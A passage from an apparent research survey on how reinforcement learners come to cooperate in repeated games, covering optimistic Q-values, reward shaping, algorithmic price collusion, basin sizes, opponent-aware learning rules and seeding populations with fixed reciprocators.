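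With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration of 2, players are satisfied with mutual cooperation but not with mutual defection. At a learning rate of 0.5, a player certain to defect becomes 25% likely to cooperate after one round of mutual defection. If both players then happen to cooperate together often enough, cooperation can become a lasting habit, which Macy and Flache call stochastic collusion.

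It works only for a narrow range of aspirations. A player with an aspiration below 1 is satisfied with mutual defection, and one with an aspiration above 3 is dissatisfied even with mutual cooperation. Macy and Flache found that letting aspirations adjust to recent payoffs did not bring them into that range.

Pavlov is an extreme case of aspiration learning, in which a player with an aspiration between 1 and 3 always repeats a satisfactory move and always changes an unsatisfactory one.

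An optimistic Q-value plays a similar role to an aspiration. At δ = 0.8, a Q-value of 7 corresponds to a payoff of 1.4 per round, while mutual defection yields only 1. But each failed attempt to cooperate lowers the Q-value for cooperating, whereas a fixed aspiration doesn't change. A Q-learner with an unresponsive partner will therefore eventually stop cooperating, except when it explores at random.

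Low aspirations also make behavior persist in other games. In a coordination game in *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, agents settled on fixed actions when their aspiration was no higher than the midpoint between the two payoffs, and behaved more randomly when it was higher. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, let players' aspirations change with their payoffs and found that the initial aspiration still affected the outcome. Reinforcement learning may also help explain the conditional cooperation that people often show in group experiments, as Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) propose in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*.

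### Setting Q-values through reward shaping

A designer can produce the same effect as optimistic Q-values by adding bonuses to the payoffs, a technique called reward shaping. In the standard form, the designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential. When play moves from s to s′, the learner receives a bonus of

δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a Q-learner with these bonuses behaves exactly like one that gets no bonuses but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s). This is because adding Φ(s) to both sides of the Q-learning update cancels out the bonus.

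Shaping can turn a pessimistic start into the successful one from the example. Among defectors, accurate estimates are 5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating in every situation, and a pair that starts with these values never leaves ALLD. With a potential of 3 after mutual defection and 8 after mutual cooperation, the learners behave as if they had started with values of 8 for defecting and 7 for cooperating in the first situation, and 13 and 12 in the second. They still begin as ALLD because shaping raises the values of both moves equally.

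The bonuses subtract 0.6 for each further round of mutual defection, add 3.4 when the pair moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and subtract 5.6 when it moves back. A pair with these bonuses and the accurate starting values would begin to cooperate steadily in round 26, as in the example.

Monica Babes, Enrique Munoz de Cote and Michael Littman applied shaping to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). In experiments they described as preliminary, their shaped agents could lead other learning agents to stable cooperation and learn the best reply to an opponent with a fixed strategy.

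### Optimistic and pessimistic starts with separate tables

Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared optimistic and pessimistic starts in simulations of two Q-learners. The optimistic learners started with Q-values equal to the value of permanent mutual cooperation, and the pessimistic ones with the value of permanent mutual defection. Each learner had its own table and explored between 1% and 10% of the time. Schaefer tested 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors and learning settings, and ran 100 games of a million rounds for each.

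Pessimistic learners cooperated less often throughout the range of games tested. But the boundary between games where cooperation emerged and games where defection dominated was in about the same place whether or not learners started out pessimistic. Whether pairs cooperated at all depended mostly on the payoffs, discount factor and learning settings rather than on starting values.

Unlike the usual definition of cooperation, Schaefer's includes pairs that alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, like the lose-shift pair in the failed example, and excludes pairs that both play grim trigger, because they never recover from mutual defection. In the simulations, each agent's starting values for cooperating and defecting were equal, so the agents did not start as ALLD.

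To predict the boundary, Schaefer extended the threshold x* into an index that also accounts for how strongly the replicator dynamics pull the population towards cooperation or defection on either side of x*.

Schaefer then compared the Q-learners with people in 24 treatments from the laboratory experiments pooled by Dal Bó and Fréchette. More Q-learners generally cooperated in games like those in which more people did, with correlations above 0.8 once the human participants had some experience. Correlations were also high for pessimistic learners, but optimistic learners predicted human cooperation better.

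This does not show that people begin with optimistic expectations. The correlation could arise because people and Q-learners respond similarly to payoffs and discount factors, even if they learn differently. The comparison also set people's opening moves in their seventh game against strategies that Q-learners had developed over a million rounds. Only one treatment could separate Schaefer's index from x*. In that treatment, x* was 35%, below the one-half mark and so favorable to cooperation, while Schaefer's index predicted little cooperation. The cooperation rate was about one-third.

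Separate learners can learn to cooperate without optimistic starting values. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) started two Q-learners with every estimate near zero. Learners with a low learning rate and a high discount factor developed Pavlov-like strategies and cooperated often. With other settings, the learners became more tolerant of each other's defections, then cooperation collapsed and the always-defect strategy (ALLD) took over.

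### How pricing agents lock in high prices

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved in *Learning to Charge More* that firms with separate Q-tables can also settle on high prices. The model allows any number of firms, and each chooses from a finite list of prices and remembers what every firm charged in the last period. The firms experiment for a fixed time, choosing prices with higher estimated values more often, and then always choose the price with the highest estimated value.

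The high price is sure to last if two conditions hold when experimentation ends. First, every firm must value the high price above any other, both after the last prices charged and after a period in which every firm charged the high price. Second, after a period in which every firm charged the high price, no firm may value any other price at more than permanent high prices are worth. Every firm then keeps charging the high price, so none ever corrects its estimate of what undercutting is worth.

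With two firms and two prices, this can be a prisoner's dilemma in which a high price means cooperation. The successful pair in the example meets both conditions by the end of round 26. After mutual cooperation, its value for cooperating is higher than its value for defecting, which is 11.92 and therefore below 15.

Starting values drawn at random can produce this lock-in, but the minimum probability that Chica and colleagues proved is small, always less than 1 in 256 with two firms and two prices. They counted starting values that make every firm rank the high price first in every situation, by a margin too large for experimentation to reverse. Such firms begin as unconditional cooperators, so the result doesn't show how defectors could come to cooperate.

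Lock-in can also happen when every estimate starts at zero. Suppose all firms choose the high price in every period of experimentation. Their estimate for the high price rises, while their estimates for choosing any other price after a period of high prices stay at zero. When experimentation ends, the high price looks best because they have never tried undercutting it.

Chica and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability of this outcome by counting only this one sequence of choices. With two firms and two prices, the bound cannot exceed 1 in 16. It is about 0.07% with the payoffs and learning rate from the example, ten periods of experimentation and a moderate amount of randomness (a softmax temperature of 1). The true probability is probably higher, because other sequences can also lead to high prices.

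The competitive price can also lock in this way if it earns a positive profit. If every estimate starts at zero, the firms can therefore reach either outcome, depending on which prices they happen to try.

### When owners choose how much their agents explore

In these studies the researchers set how much agents explore, but an agent's owner could choose the exploration rate to gain an advantage. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studied this choice for two Q-learners with random starting values and no memory, so each learner has one estimate per move instead of one for each move in each situation.

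If neither agent explores, the starting values determine the outcome. With the payoffs and learning rate from the example, two agents that initially value defection at 8 and cooperation at 7 will defect for 21 rounds and then cooperate forever. If they initially value cooperation at 4 instead, they never cooperate. Once agents cooperate, they continue because they don't try defecting again. They can't retaliate, because they don't remember what the other player did.

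Conjeaud proved that at every equilibrium of this choice, both owners earn more than they would from mutual defection. In one such equilibrium, neither agent ever explores. Some starting values then lead to permanent cooperation, and none give an owner a lower long-run average payoff than mutual defection would. An owner that switches to exploration does worse, because both agents eventually learn to prefer defection and the exploring agent still cooperates occasionally by chance, which benefits only its rival.

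The same conclusion holds when owners can also choose the starting values. Continued exploration by both agents limits how long extreme starting values matter, because the agents' estimates eventually enter the range of values that the game can produce.

Starting values or early luck may still matter after many rounds. Conjeaud ran 1,000 pairs of learners with an exploration rate of 0.1 and payoffs of 3.7, 3.4, 2 and 1.7. After 100,000 rounds, the pairs had split into two groups, one with high estimates that kept returning to periods of cooperation and one with low estimates that mostly defected.

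In further simulations, Conjeaud found another equilibrium, in which exploration rates are positive but higher than would be best for the owners jointly. An agent that explores more discovers sooner that it can gain by defecting, and can exploit its partner until the partner discovers this too. If either agent explores too much, the periods of cooperation disappear.

### Whether the cooperation is an artifact of the starting values

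One could object that researchers get cooperation by choosing starting values that produce it, and for the path without exploration this is largely correct. The two learners always make the same move, so they never receive T or S. In the example, they would follow the same path if T were 5 instead of 4, even though Pavlov would then not be an equilibrium.

The difference between T = 4 and T = 5 appears if a player learns the true value of defecting. When T is 4, a player that defects once against Pavlov gets 4, then 1 in a round of mutual defection, and 3 in every round after that. This is worth 14.4, less than the 15 from continued cooperation. When T is 5, the same deviation is worth 15.4, so an accurate learner would defect. Optimistic values start the cooperation in both cases, but it would survive accurate estimates only when T is 4.

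Economists make a similar distinction for pricing agents. Emilio Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if the threat of punishment sustains it, and spurious if the agents have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Chica and colleagues classify the lock-in that results from initial estimates of zero as spurious. They also describe agents whose learned tables would lead them to punish a price cut, some of them with what amounts to a grim trigger strategy. Researchers can tell the two kinds of collusion apart by forcing one agent to cut its price and watching how its rivals respond.

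Other evidence suggests that spurious cooperation depends on agents learning only from the moves they make. In 2022, John Asker and colleagues studied a simple market in which such agents could keep prices close to the monopoly level. Agents set competitive prices when they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, using the profits those prices would have earned.

The objection also applies to lasting defection. A pair that begins with Q(DD, C) at 4 defects forever only because it never tests an estimate that is too low. Even a starting value of zero is pessimistic or optimistic depending on the payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it is pessimistic, because even permanent mutual defection is worth 5. Subtracting 4 from every payoff leaves the players' incentives unchanged but makes zero optimistic, because permanent cooperation is then worth −5 and permanent defection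 −15.

The simulations by Schaefer and by Ding and colleagues are better evidence that cooperation does not require carefully chosen starting values. Their learners kept exploring, and some learned to cooperate even when their starting values were pessimistic or near zero. However, the learners did not start with a firm preference for defection in every situation (ALLD), so the simulations don't show how often separate learners escape from it.

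Cooperation that depends on starting values may also be temporary. Conjeaud cites proofs by Dolgopolov and by Xu and Zhao about Q-learners that have no memory and explore by occasionally making a random move. They show that as exploration becomes rare, only mutual defection remains stable in the very long run. Dolgopolov found that some cooperation can remain stable under a different exploration rule, in which a move is less likely the lower its estimated value. These proofs don't cover learners that remember the previous round and so can punish defection.

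## How large the cooperative basin is and which learning rules enlarge it

The Q-learners that escaped defection in the worked example began from carefully chosen values. To find out how common such starts are, researchers usually run the learning process from many random starting points and count the runs that end in cooperation. The count depends partly on how they draw those points.

### Measuring a basin

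Martucci and colleagues simplify the repeated prisoner's dilemma enough to work out much of the answer without simulation. Their two learners remember only whether both players cooperated in the last round. This leaves four strategies: ALLD, ALLC, one-round grim trigger, and anti-grim trigger, which defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates otherwise. The two learners can therefore start from 16 strategy pairs.

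Each learner keeps its strategy fixed for a long batch of rounds while it works out the value of every move against its partner's current strategy. It then moves its Q-values a fraction α of the way towards these new values. If α is 1, it switches to its best reply at once. Learners also skip some updates at random, so one may change its strategy while the other doesn't.

Over a range of discount factors, the best reply to grim trigger is grim trigger, and the best reply to each of the other three strategies is ALLD. Two grim players therefore keep playing grim trigger. If only one player starts with grim trigger, the outcome depends on who updates first. The other player may adopt grim trigger, or the grim player may switch to ALLD, and with full steps the two outcomes are equally likely. Of the 16 starting pairs of strategies, one has two grim players and six have one, so grim trigger's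 basin is (1 + 6 × ½)/16, or 25%.

That figure assumes that all 16 combinations are equally likely. If each learner instead has a 90% chance of starting as ALLD and a 10% chance of starting with grim trigger, both start as ALLD 81% of the time, and the chance of ending at grim trigger falls to 10%. That chance is zero if both learners always start as ALLD.

Optimistic starting values helped the Q-learners in the worked example escape defection, but they can't do the same for these defectors, because each learner here corrects its estimates for both moves, including the one it hasn't tried.

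Martucci and colleagues prove that grim trigger's basin lies between 1/16 and 3/4 at any update speed, if all 16 starting combinations of strategies are equally likely. It can't be smaller than 1/16 because two players who both start with grim trigger always keep that strategy. It can't exceed 3/4 because in four of the combinations neither player cooperates after mutual cooperation. Defecting is then the best reply for both, and neither ever gains a reason to change.

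### When both outcomes are stable

These bounds apply only when grim trigger and ALLD are both stable, which depends on the discount factor δ. With T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.2, S = 0 and an exploration rate of 0.1, both are stable when δ is between 0.29 and 0.97. Below 0.29, players value future payoffs too little to forgo the immediate gain from defecting.

Above 0.97, only ALLD is stable again. A very patient player facing grim trigger does better to keep cooperating, because its partner may cooperate by chance in the same round. The best reply to grim trigger is therefore ALLC, and the best reply to ALLC is ALLD. Proposition 14 contradicts the paper's list of contributions, which describes this range as one where only cooperation is stable.

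The upper limit disappears if agents lose enough payoff by offering cooperation. With P = 0.5 instead of 0.2, both strategies are stable at every δ above 0.48.

### Why slow updating can favour either side

When α is small, a learner drifts towards its best reply instead of jumping to it. What matters is the gap between its Q-values for defecting and cooperating. After each update,

new gap = (1 − α) × old gap + α × target gap

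where the target gap is the true difference in value against the partner's current strategy. The learner changes its move when the gap crosses zero. A large target gap pulls it across sooner.

Suppose an ALLD player is paired with a grim player, with T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.5, S = 0 and δ = 0.75. After mutual cooperation, the ALLD player would gain 0.38 by cooperating, and the grim player would gain 0.49 by defecting. If both start with a gap of 1 in favour of their present move and α is 0.01, the ALLD player needs 129 updates to switch, but the grim player needs only 112, so the pair ends in defection. At δ = 0.95, cooperating with a grim player is worth much more, so the ALLD player switches after only 52 updates and both players end up playing grim trigger.

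Martucci and colleagues give a formula for the outcome of this race. If G is the ALLD player's target gap and A is the grim player's, the chance of ending at grim trigger is G/(2A) when G is smaller than A and 1 − A/(2G) when G is larger. The table applies the formula to these payoffs, with an exploration rate of 0.1. The last column covers the earlier learners, which each have a 90% chance of starting as ALLD and a 10% chance of starting with grim trigger.

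| δ | G | A | Chance of grim trigger from one ALLD and one grim player | Chance from the mostly defecting start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 39% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 0.49 | 83% | 16% |
| Any of these, full steps | | | 50% | 10% |

Slow updating therefore favors whichever outcome has the larger value gap. It nearly eliminates grim trigger at δ = 0.5 and makes it the likely result at δ = 0.95. Even at δ = 0.95, a mostly defecting start leads to grim trigger only about one time in six, because slow updating does not help pairs in which both players start as ALLD.

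How the starting values are drawn matters here too. The formula assumes that starting gaps of every size are equally likely. If each Q-value is instead drawn independently and uniformly, small gaps are more common, and the 39% in the table becomes 42%.

Slow updating can also keep two unconditional cooperators (ALLC) cooperating, whereas full steps take them to ALLD. With small steps, a player may learn to defect after a defection before it learns to defect after mutual cooperation. It is then playing grim trigger, and if its partner learns in the same order, both keep playing it.

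Over all 16 combinations, with R = 0.8 and P = 0.5, very patient learners that rarely explore reach grim trigger from between 34% and 69% of starts when they update slowly, compared with 25% when they take full steps. In one of the simulated settings, slow updating increased the basin by almost 150%.

### Grim trigger's basin and lasting cooperation

Players can end at grim trigger and still rarely cooperate. With an exploration rate of 0.1, each player makes the move it doesn't favour in 5% of rounds. Two grim players who are cooperating continue for about ten rounds before one defects by chance. They then need about 400 rounds to resume, because both must cooperate by chance in the same round. In the long run, they both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds, compared with 0.25% for two ALLD players and 82% for two Pavlov players.

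For this reason, *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* counts only Pavlov as robust cooperation. Pavlov needs the full one-round memory, which gives each learner 16 strategies and a pair 256 combinations. Its basin varies enormously with the learning rule:

| How the learners update | Share that reaches Pavlov |
|---|---|
| Exact values, full steps | at most 1.6% |
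| Exact values, small steps | at most 40–50% |
| Values estimated from a limited sample of rounds | over 80% |

The figures in the first row come from counting combinations, at most four of which lead to Pavlov. The figures in the second row come from runs started from 250 random sets of Q-values, with δ = 0.99. In those runs, Pavlov did best when the learning and exploration rates were both below 0.1.

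### Noise from small samples

The learners in the last row of the table also hold their strategies fixed for a batch of rounds, but they estimate values from what happens in the batch. Some of these estimates are very poor because they rest on so few rounds. In a batch of 4,096 rounds with an exploration rate of 0.1, two ALLD players both cooperate by chance in only about ten rounds. Each player cooperates again after mutual cooperation about once every two batches, so a single lucky or unlucky round can determine its estimate of that move's value.

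Such errors approximately double cooperation. The main simulations used a learning rate of 0.3, at which learners with exact values usually end at ALLD. With sampled values, the share of pairs at Pavlov rose steadily to more than 80% of 1,000 runs, while the shares at ALLD and grim trigger rose at first and then fell.

Noise seems to help cooperation by moving pairs out of ALLD and grim trigger more often than it moves them out of Pavlov. A pair can start in defection's basin, spend some time at ALLD and leave later, so noise doesn't enlarge the cooperative basin in the usual sense.

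The result holds for a wide range of batch sizes, from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not for all exploration rates. At 0.3 there was little cooperation, and at 0.03 learning was consistently slower. Even with good settings, learners that update in batches need around 100,000 rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and learners that update after every round need about a million. For firms that change prices every 15 minutes, that is about 3 years and 29 years, respectively.

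### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

LOLA, which kept Hutter's fair agents cooperating, was the first of a family of learning rules in which an agent predicts how its partner will update and tries to influence that update.

In one version of the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, a player who hunts hare gets 3, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. If a learner hunts stag with probability x and its partner does so with probability y, the learner's expected payoff is 4xy + 3(1 − x). The ordinary gradient for x is 4y − 3, so the learner becomes more likely to hunt stag only if y is above three quarters.

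By the same calculation, the partner's gradient is 4x − 3. If the learner raises x slightly, the partner's next step in y will be larger by 4η times that amount, where η is the partner's step size. Each unit of y is worth 4x to the learner. Anticipating the partner's step therefore adds 16ηx to the learner's gradient:

(4y − 3) + 16ηx

Suppose η is 0.02. If both players hunt stag 70% of the time, the ordinary gradient is −0.2 and the added term is 0.224, so the learner hunts stag more often instead of less. If both hunt stag only 10% of the time, the ordinary gradient is −2.6 and the added term is 0.032, which makes almost no difference. The added term is small in this case because a learner that rarely hunts stag gains little from making its partner more cooperative.

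*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) measures how much anticipating future learning enlarges the cooperative basin. It tests Meta-MAPG, a rule that looks several updates ahead and accounts for both the partner's future learning and the learner's own. In the stag hunt, the pairs' starting probabilities came from a grid of 441 combinations. Ordinary gradient learners reached cooperation from 27.0% of the grid, and Meta-MAPG learners from 42.6%.

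Meta-MAPG succeeded from 72 grid points where ordinary learners failed. Most of these points were close to the border between the two basins, as expected from the calculation above. Meta-MAPG also succeeded from every point where ordinary learners did.

To find out which part of the rule matters, Shcherbinin and colleagues switched its parts on and off in 100 runs of each game.

| What the learner anticipates | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
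|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 8% |
| Its own future learning | 27% | 8% |
| Its partner's future learning | 42% | 32% |
| Both | 42% | 37% |

Anticipating the partner accounts for all of the improvement in the stag hunt and most of it in the prisoner's dilemma, where 100 runs are too few to distinguish 32% from 37%. In both games, most starts still ended in defection. A stronger correction helped more, and at the highest strength tested, learners succeeded from 62.8% of starts in the stag hunt. Larger steps alone did not help. When Shcherbinin and colleagues raised the ordinary learners' step size to match the size of Meta-MAPG's early updates, those learners succeeded from only 27.2% of starts.

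The correction doesn't vanish at an equilibrium, so learners that keep using it settle slightly away from the equilibrium of the original game. They can avoid this by phasing out the correction once they are inside the cooperative basin. In 80 runs of the stag hunt, learners that phased it out cooperated about as often as those that kept it.

The evidence from neural networks is much weaker. All 100 runs of a prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection, with or without anticipation. The networks had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't reward cooperation, and the test provides little evidence about whether anticipation would help networks that could. In a cooking game that requires two players to work together, one run with anticipation did extremely well, but at least half of the runs under each learning rule scored zero.

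How far ahead a learner looks can also matter. In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) built an agent called FURTHER that maximises its average payoff over an unlimited future while accounting for how the others will learn. They tested it in a game where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which choice is better. Its partner was a Q-learner whose starting values favoured the Q-learner's own preferred choice.

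FURTHER kept making the other choice and earned nothing until the partner's estimate fell far enough for the partner to switch. From then on, FURTHER earned the highest payoff in every round. An agent that anticipated the partner's learning but discounted the future often settled for the worse outcome. Foresight can thus overcome a partner's unfavourable starting values, but FURTHER used it to reach its own preferred outcome in a game where both players already benefited from matching each other.

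### When the start stops mattering

Kim and colleagues show that where a group of learners ends up generally depends on their starting policies. This dependence disappears if random disturbances affect every learner's updates, can move each learner from any policy to any other, and fade over time. If only one learner's updates are noisy, the outcome no longer depends on that learner's starting policy but still depends on the others'.

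Kim and colleagues note that many common exploration schemes meet the requirement that learners try every move in every situation infinitely often, while gradually coming to choose the move they think best. Two defectors can fail to meet it even if each explores infinitely often. For example, if each explores with probability 1/t in round t and picks its exploratory move at random, the expected number of rounds in which both cooperate by chance is only 0.41, however long they play. So they may never find out what follows mutual cooperation. If they explore with probability 1/√t instead, mutual cooperation keeps recurring.

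Forgetting the start doesn't guarantee cooperation, as the proofs by Dolgopolov and by Xu and Zhao about Q-learners without memory show.

*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* tests learners that remember the previous round and never stop exploring. They never settle on one strategy, so the study measures the share of time they spend at each. For every combination of learning settings, it compares ten starts, including optimistic values, pessimistic values and the exact values that two ALLD players would learn. The starts count as forgotten if, after 200 million rounds, the share of time spent at each of five common strategy pairs differs by less than 5 percentage points across all ten.

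By this standard, the starting conditions stopped affecting behaviour when the learning and exploration rates were high enough, generally 0.1 or more. At lower rates, they still affected behaviour after 200 million rounds, or about 5,700 years for firms that change prices every 15 minutes. The study conjectures, without proving it, that the shares of time eventually become the same from every start if the learning rate is low enough.

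One of the ten starts in these simulations is a firm preference for defection (ALLD), which Schaefer and Ding and colleagues did not use as a start for their learners. Separate Q-learners can leave ALLD and, with suitable payoffs, cooperate most of the time.

The study also offers a rule for predicting which strategy will dominate. Random errors disrupt a strategy most easily in the situation where its preferred move has the smallest advantage. Pavlov should therefore outlast ALLD if its smallest advantage is larger than ALLD's. When exploration is rare, this requires

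δ > (T − R + P − S)/(R − P)

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1, so no discount factor is high enough. The rule therefore predicts that the pair in the worked example would eventually spend more time defecting if it kept exploring. One set of payoffs used in the study of sampling noise was T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.7. The threshold rises to 0.90 at an exploration rate of 0.1, still below the study's discount factor of 0.99.

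The rule is a heuristic, but it predicted outcomes well across 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. It was much better at predicting whether mutual defection would take up more than half of the rounds than whether mutual cooperation would. Near the threshold, pairs often spend many rounds with one player cooperating and the other defecting.

### A small bias towards cooperation

Learning settings that help a pair of learners leave defection can also make their cooperation break down. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) found this trade-off among Q-learners without memory. The payoffs were T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −0.5, and both learners began with a slight preference for defecting. With a learning rate of 0.1, no pair left defection within 10,000 rounds at any exploration rate tested.

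With a learning rate of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.1, 92% of pairs left defection at some point, but they soon returned to it, and both players cooperated in only 16% of rounds. Raising the exploration rate to 0.2 led every pair to leave defection at some point but lowered their average payoff from 1.16 to 1.07.

Compte then let a player cooperate whenever its Q-value for cooperating, plus a fixed bias, exceeded its Q-value for defecting. The next table shows the results, averaged over 90 runs, when only one player had such a bias.

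| Bias of one player | Rounds in which both cooperated | Payoff of the unbiased player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1.16 |
| 0.02 | 39% | 1.41 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 1.56 |
| 0.06 | 53% | 1.66 |
| 0.08 | 19% | 1.89 |

The starting Q-values were 0.95 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so a player with a bias of 0.02 or 0.04 still began by preferring to defect. The bias works later, when it makes cooperative periods less likely to collapse and shortens periods of defection. A player with a bias of 0.04 earned 1.45, compared with 1.16 without one, so a self-interested owner would have reason to choose the bias.

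If the bias is too strong, the unbiased partner can exploit it. At a bias of 0.08, the partner earned almost as much as it would have from permanent mutual cooperation, although both players cooperated in fewer than one round in five. All these runs began from the same unfavourable Q-values, so they show that a small bias can overcome one bad start, but not that it would work from every start.

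## Ways out of defection: fixed reciprocators, partner choice and local clusters

A self-interested learner has a reason to stop defecting once it gets back more reward from each act of cooperation than it gives up. The reward it gets back depends on the setting as well as the learning rule. Researchers have increased this reward by adding agents that always reciprocate, letting agents choose their partners, and placing agents on a grid where they keep meeting the same neighbours.

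### Seeding with fixed reciprocators

Seeding means placing a minority of agents with fixed or specially trained behaviour in a population to influence the rest. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested seeding on ten agents that met at random and knew each other only by reputation. Each agent's reputation was either good or bad, and a shared rule, or norm, updated it after every encounter. Under a norm called stern judging, an agent gets a good reputation by cooperating with a good partner or defecting against a bad one, and a bad reputation otherwise. Once everyone follows this norm and cooperates only with good partners, no other strategy can invade.

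Q-learners did not reach that state on their own. With b/c = 5, they cooperated only slightly more under stern judging than under a norm that ignored their actions. Even with b/c = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. A model of agents that imitate successful strategies predicts about 70% for a population of ten at b/c = 5.

The Q-learners fail because defection is still an equilibrium. An agent gains nothing from a good reputation if nobody rewards it. Reputation also doesn't predict behavior among defectors, because a defector gets a good reputation whenever it defects against a partner with a bad one. In a population of unconditional defectors, about half therefore have a good reputation at any time.

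Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with fixed reciprocators, which always cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones. When the reciprocators made up about 20% of the population, the remaining learners reliably switched to cooperation.

The payoffs explain why the tipping point is near 20%. Suppose all the other learners defect. A learner that cooperates with a good partner loses c but gets a good reputation, so it gains b if its next partner is a fixed reciprocator. If a share f of its possible partners are fixed reciprocators, cooperating is worthwhile when fb exceeds c, so f must be above c/b, which is one fifth. With nine possible partners, one fixed reciprocator makes f 11% and two make it 22%. Each learner that starts to reciprocate then raises the share of reciprocators among the other learners' possible partners. The required share was the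 same in populations of other sizes.

The learners adopted the reciprocators' strategy instead of cooperating unconditionally (ALLC). Under stern judging, an agent that cooperates with a partner who has a bad reputation gets one too, so ALLC would have damaged the learners' reputations. Seeding the population with fixed reciprocators did not have this effect under a norm that gave everyone a bad reputation, because the reciprocators also defected against everyone.

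### Why a permanent seed differs from a biased start

A learner that starts as a reciprocator may not remain one, as the breakdown of cooperation among Hutter's naive learners showed. A fixed reciprocator can't become too forgiving, or learn to defect during the early period when most of its partners defect. The return on cooperating therefore never falls below fb, even after every learner has become a defector, whereas a starting bias provides a similar return only until learning weakens the bias.

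The fixed behaviour must also be conditional. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of Q-learners with neural networks on games of ten rounds, with b = 2 and c = 1. Two agents that both learned from scratch did not cooperate. A single learner learned to cooperate with a partner that always played TFT, but to exploit one that always played ALLC.

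### Fewer seeds, and norms that agents must learn

Anastassacos and colleagues tested a reward that combined an agent's actual payoff with the payoff it would get from playing a copy of itself. This reward lowers the required share of seeds. It favours cooperation directly, because a defector earns 0 against its copy and a cooperator earns b − c. The table shows the results at b/c = 5.

| Norm | Fixed reciprocators | Reward includes playing a copy | Cooperation |
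|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging, imposed | none | no | little |
| Stern judging, imposed | about 20% | no | reliably high |
| Stern judging, imposed | none | yes | up to 75% |
| Stern judging, imposed | 5% | yes | at least 90% |
| Learned by the agents | 50% | no | 30% |
| Learned by the agents | 50% | yes | 80% |

Without seeds, the new reward left a coordination problem. Some agents learned to cooperate with partners labelled good and others with partners labelled bad, so they often failed to cooperate with each other. Adding a few fixed reciprocators was enough to get agents to reward the same label. The 5% figure must come from a population larger than ten, because 5% of ten is half an agent. It is unclear how much weight the learners gave to the payoff from playing a copy of themselves, because the formula and its description are inconsistent about whether the 0.6 applies to that payoff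 or to the actual one.

In the last two rows, a randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter without reward, and no central authority applied a norm. Cooperating no longer reliably earned learners a good reputation, so they cooperated with each other only 30% of the time, even when half the population reciprocated. Adding the self-play reward raised this to 80%, and the agents usually settled on a simpler norm in which cooperating is always good and defecting always bad. The 20% threshold therefore applies only where something already enforces a working norm.

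### Seeds that learn

A seed can also be a learner whose reward keeps it reciprocating, such as the Reciprocators that Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) built in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much the other player has helped or harmed it, minus how much it has helped or harmed the other player. Its extra reward is this balance multiplied by the effect of its latest move on the other player, so it gains by helping a player that has helped it and by harming one that has harmed it.

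The test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two naive learners earned −1.98 each, so they defected almost all the time. Against a Reciprocator, a naive learner earned −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03, so both cooperated nearly always. Influencing another learner does not always lead to mutual cooperation. MFOS, an agent that learns over many training runs to influence how its opponents learn, earned −0.65 against a naive learner, which earned −1.88.

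Those figures come from exact calculations of expected payoffs. When Zhou and colleagues trained the agents on sampled games instead, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell repeatedly. The Reciprocator measures help relative to its prediction of the other player's behavior, so once a naive learner cooperates predictably, that cooperation no longer counts as help. The extra reward then fades, and the Reciprocator begins to exploit the naive learner. The naive learner responds by defecting more often, which restores the extra reward's influence, and cooperation recovers.

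All of these games had two players, so the Reciprocator was the naive learner's only partner. In a population of ten, one Reciprocator would be just one of each learner's nine possible partners.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) put one learner among nine agents that defected by default. The learner used COOPER, a method that learns both how to rate other agents and how to act on the ratings. The defectors followed a fixed rule and cooperated only with partners whose reputation was above 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Everyone started at 0, and each act of cooperation raised a player's rating with its partner by 0.25. An agent therefore had to cooperate with a defector three times, unless gossip helped, before the defector would cooperate in return, and the defectors never did this for each other.

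The COOPER agent learned to keep cooperating until it passed the threshold. Its partners then cooperated with it, which improved their own ratings, and they began to cooperate among themselves. The agents shared their ratings with neighbours in a network, so the change spread quickly when the COOPER agent was well connected.

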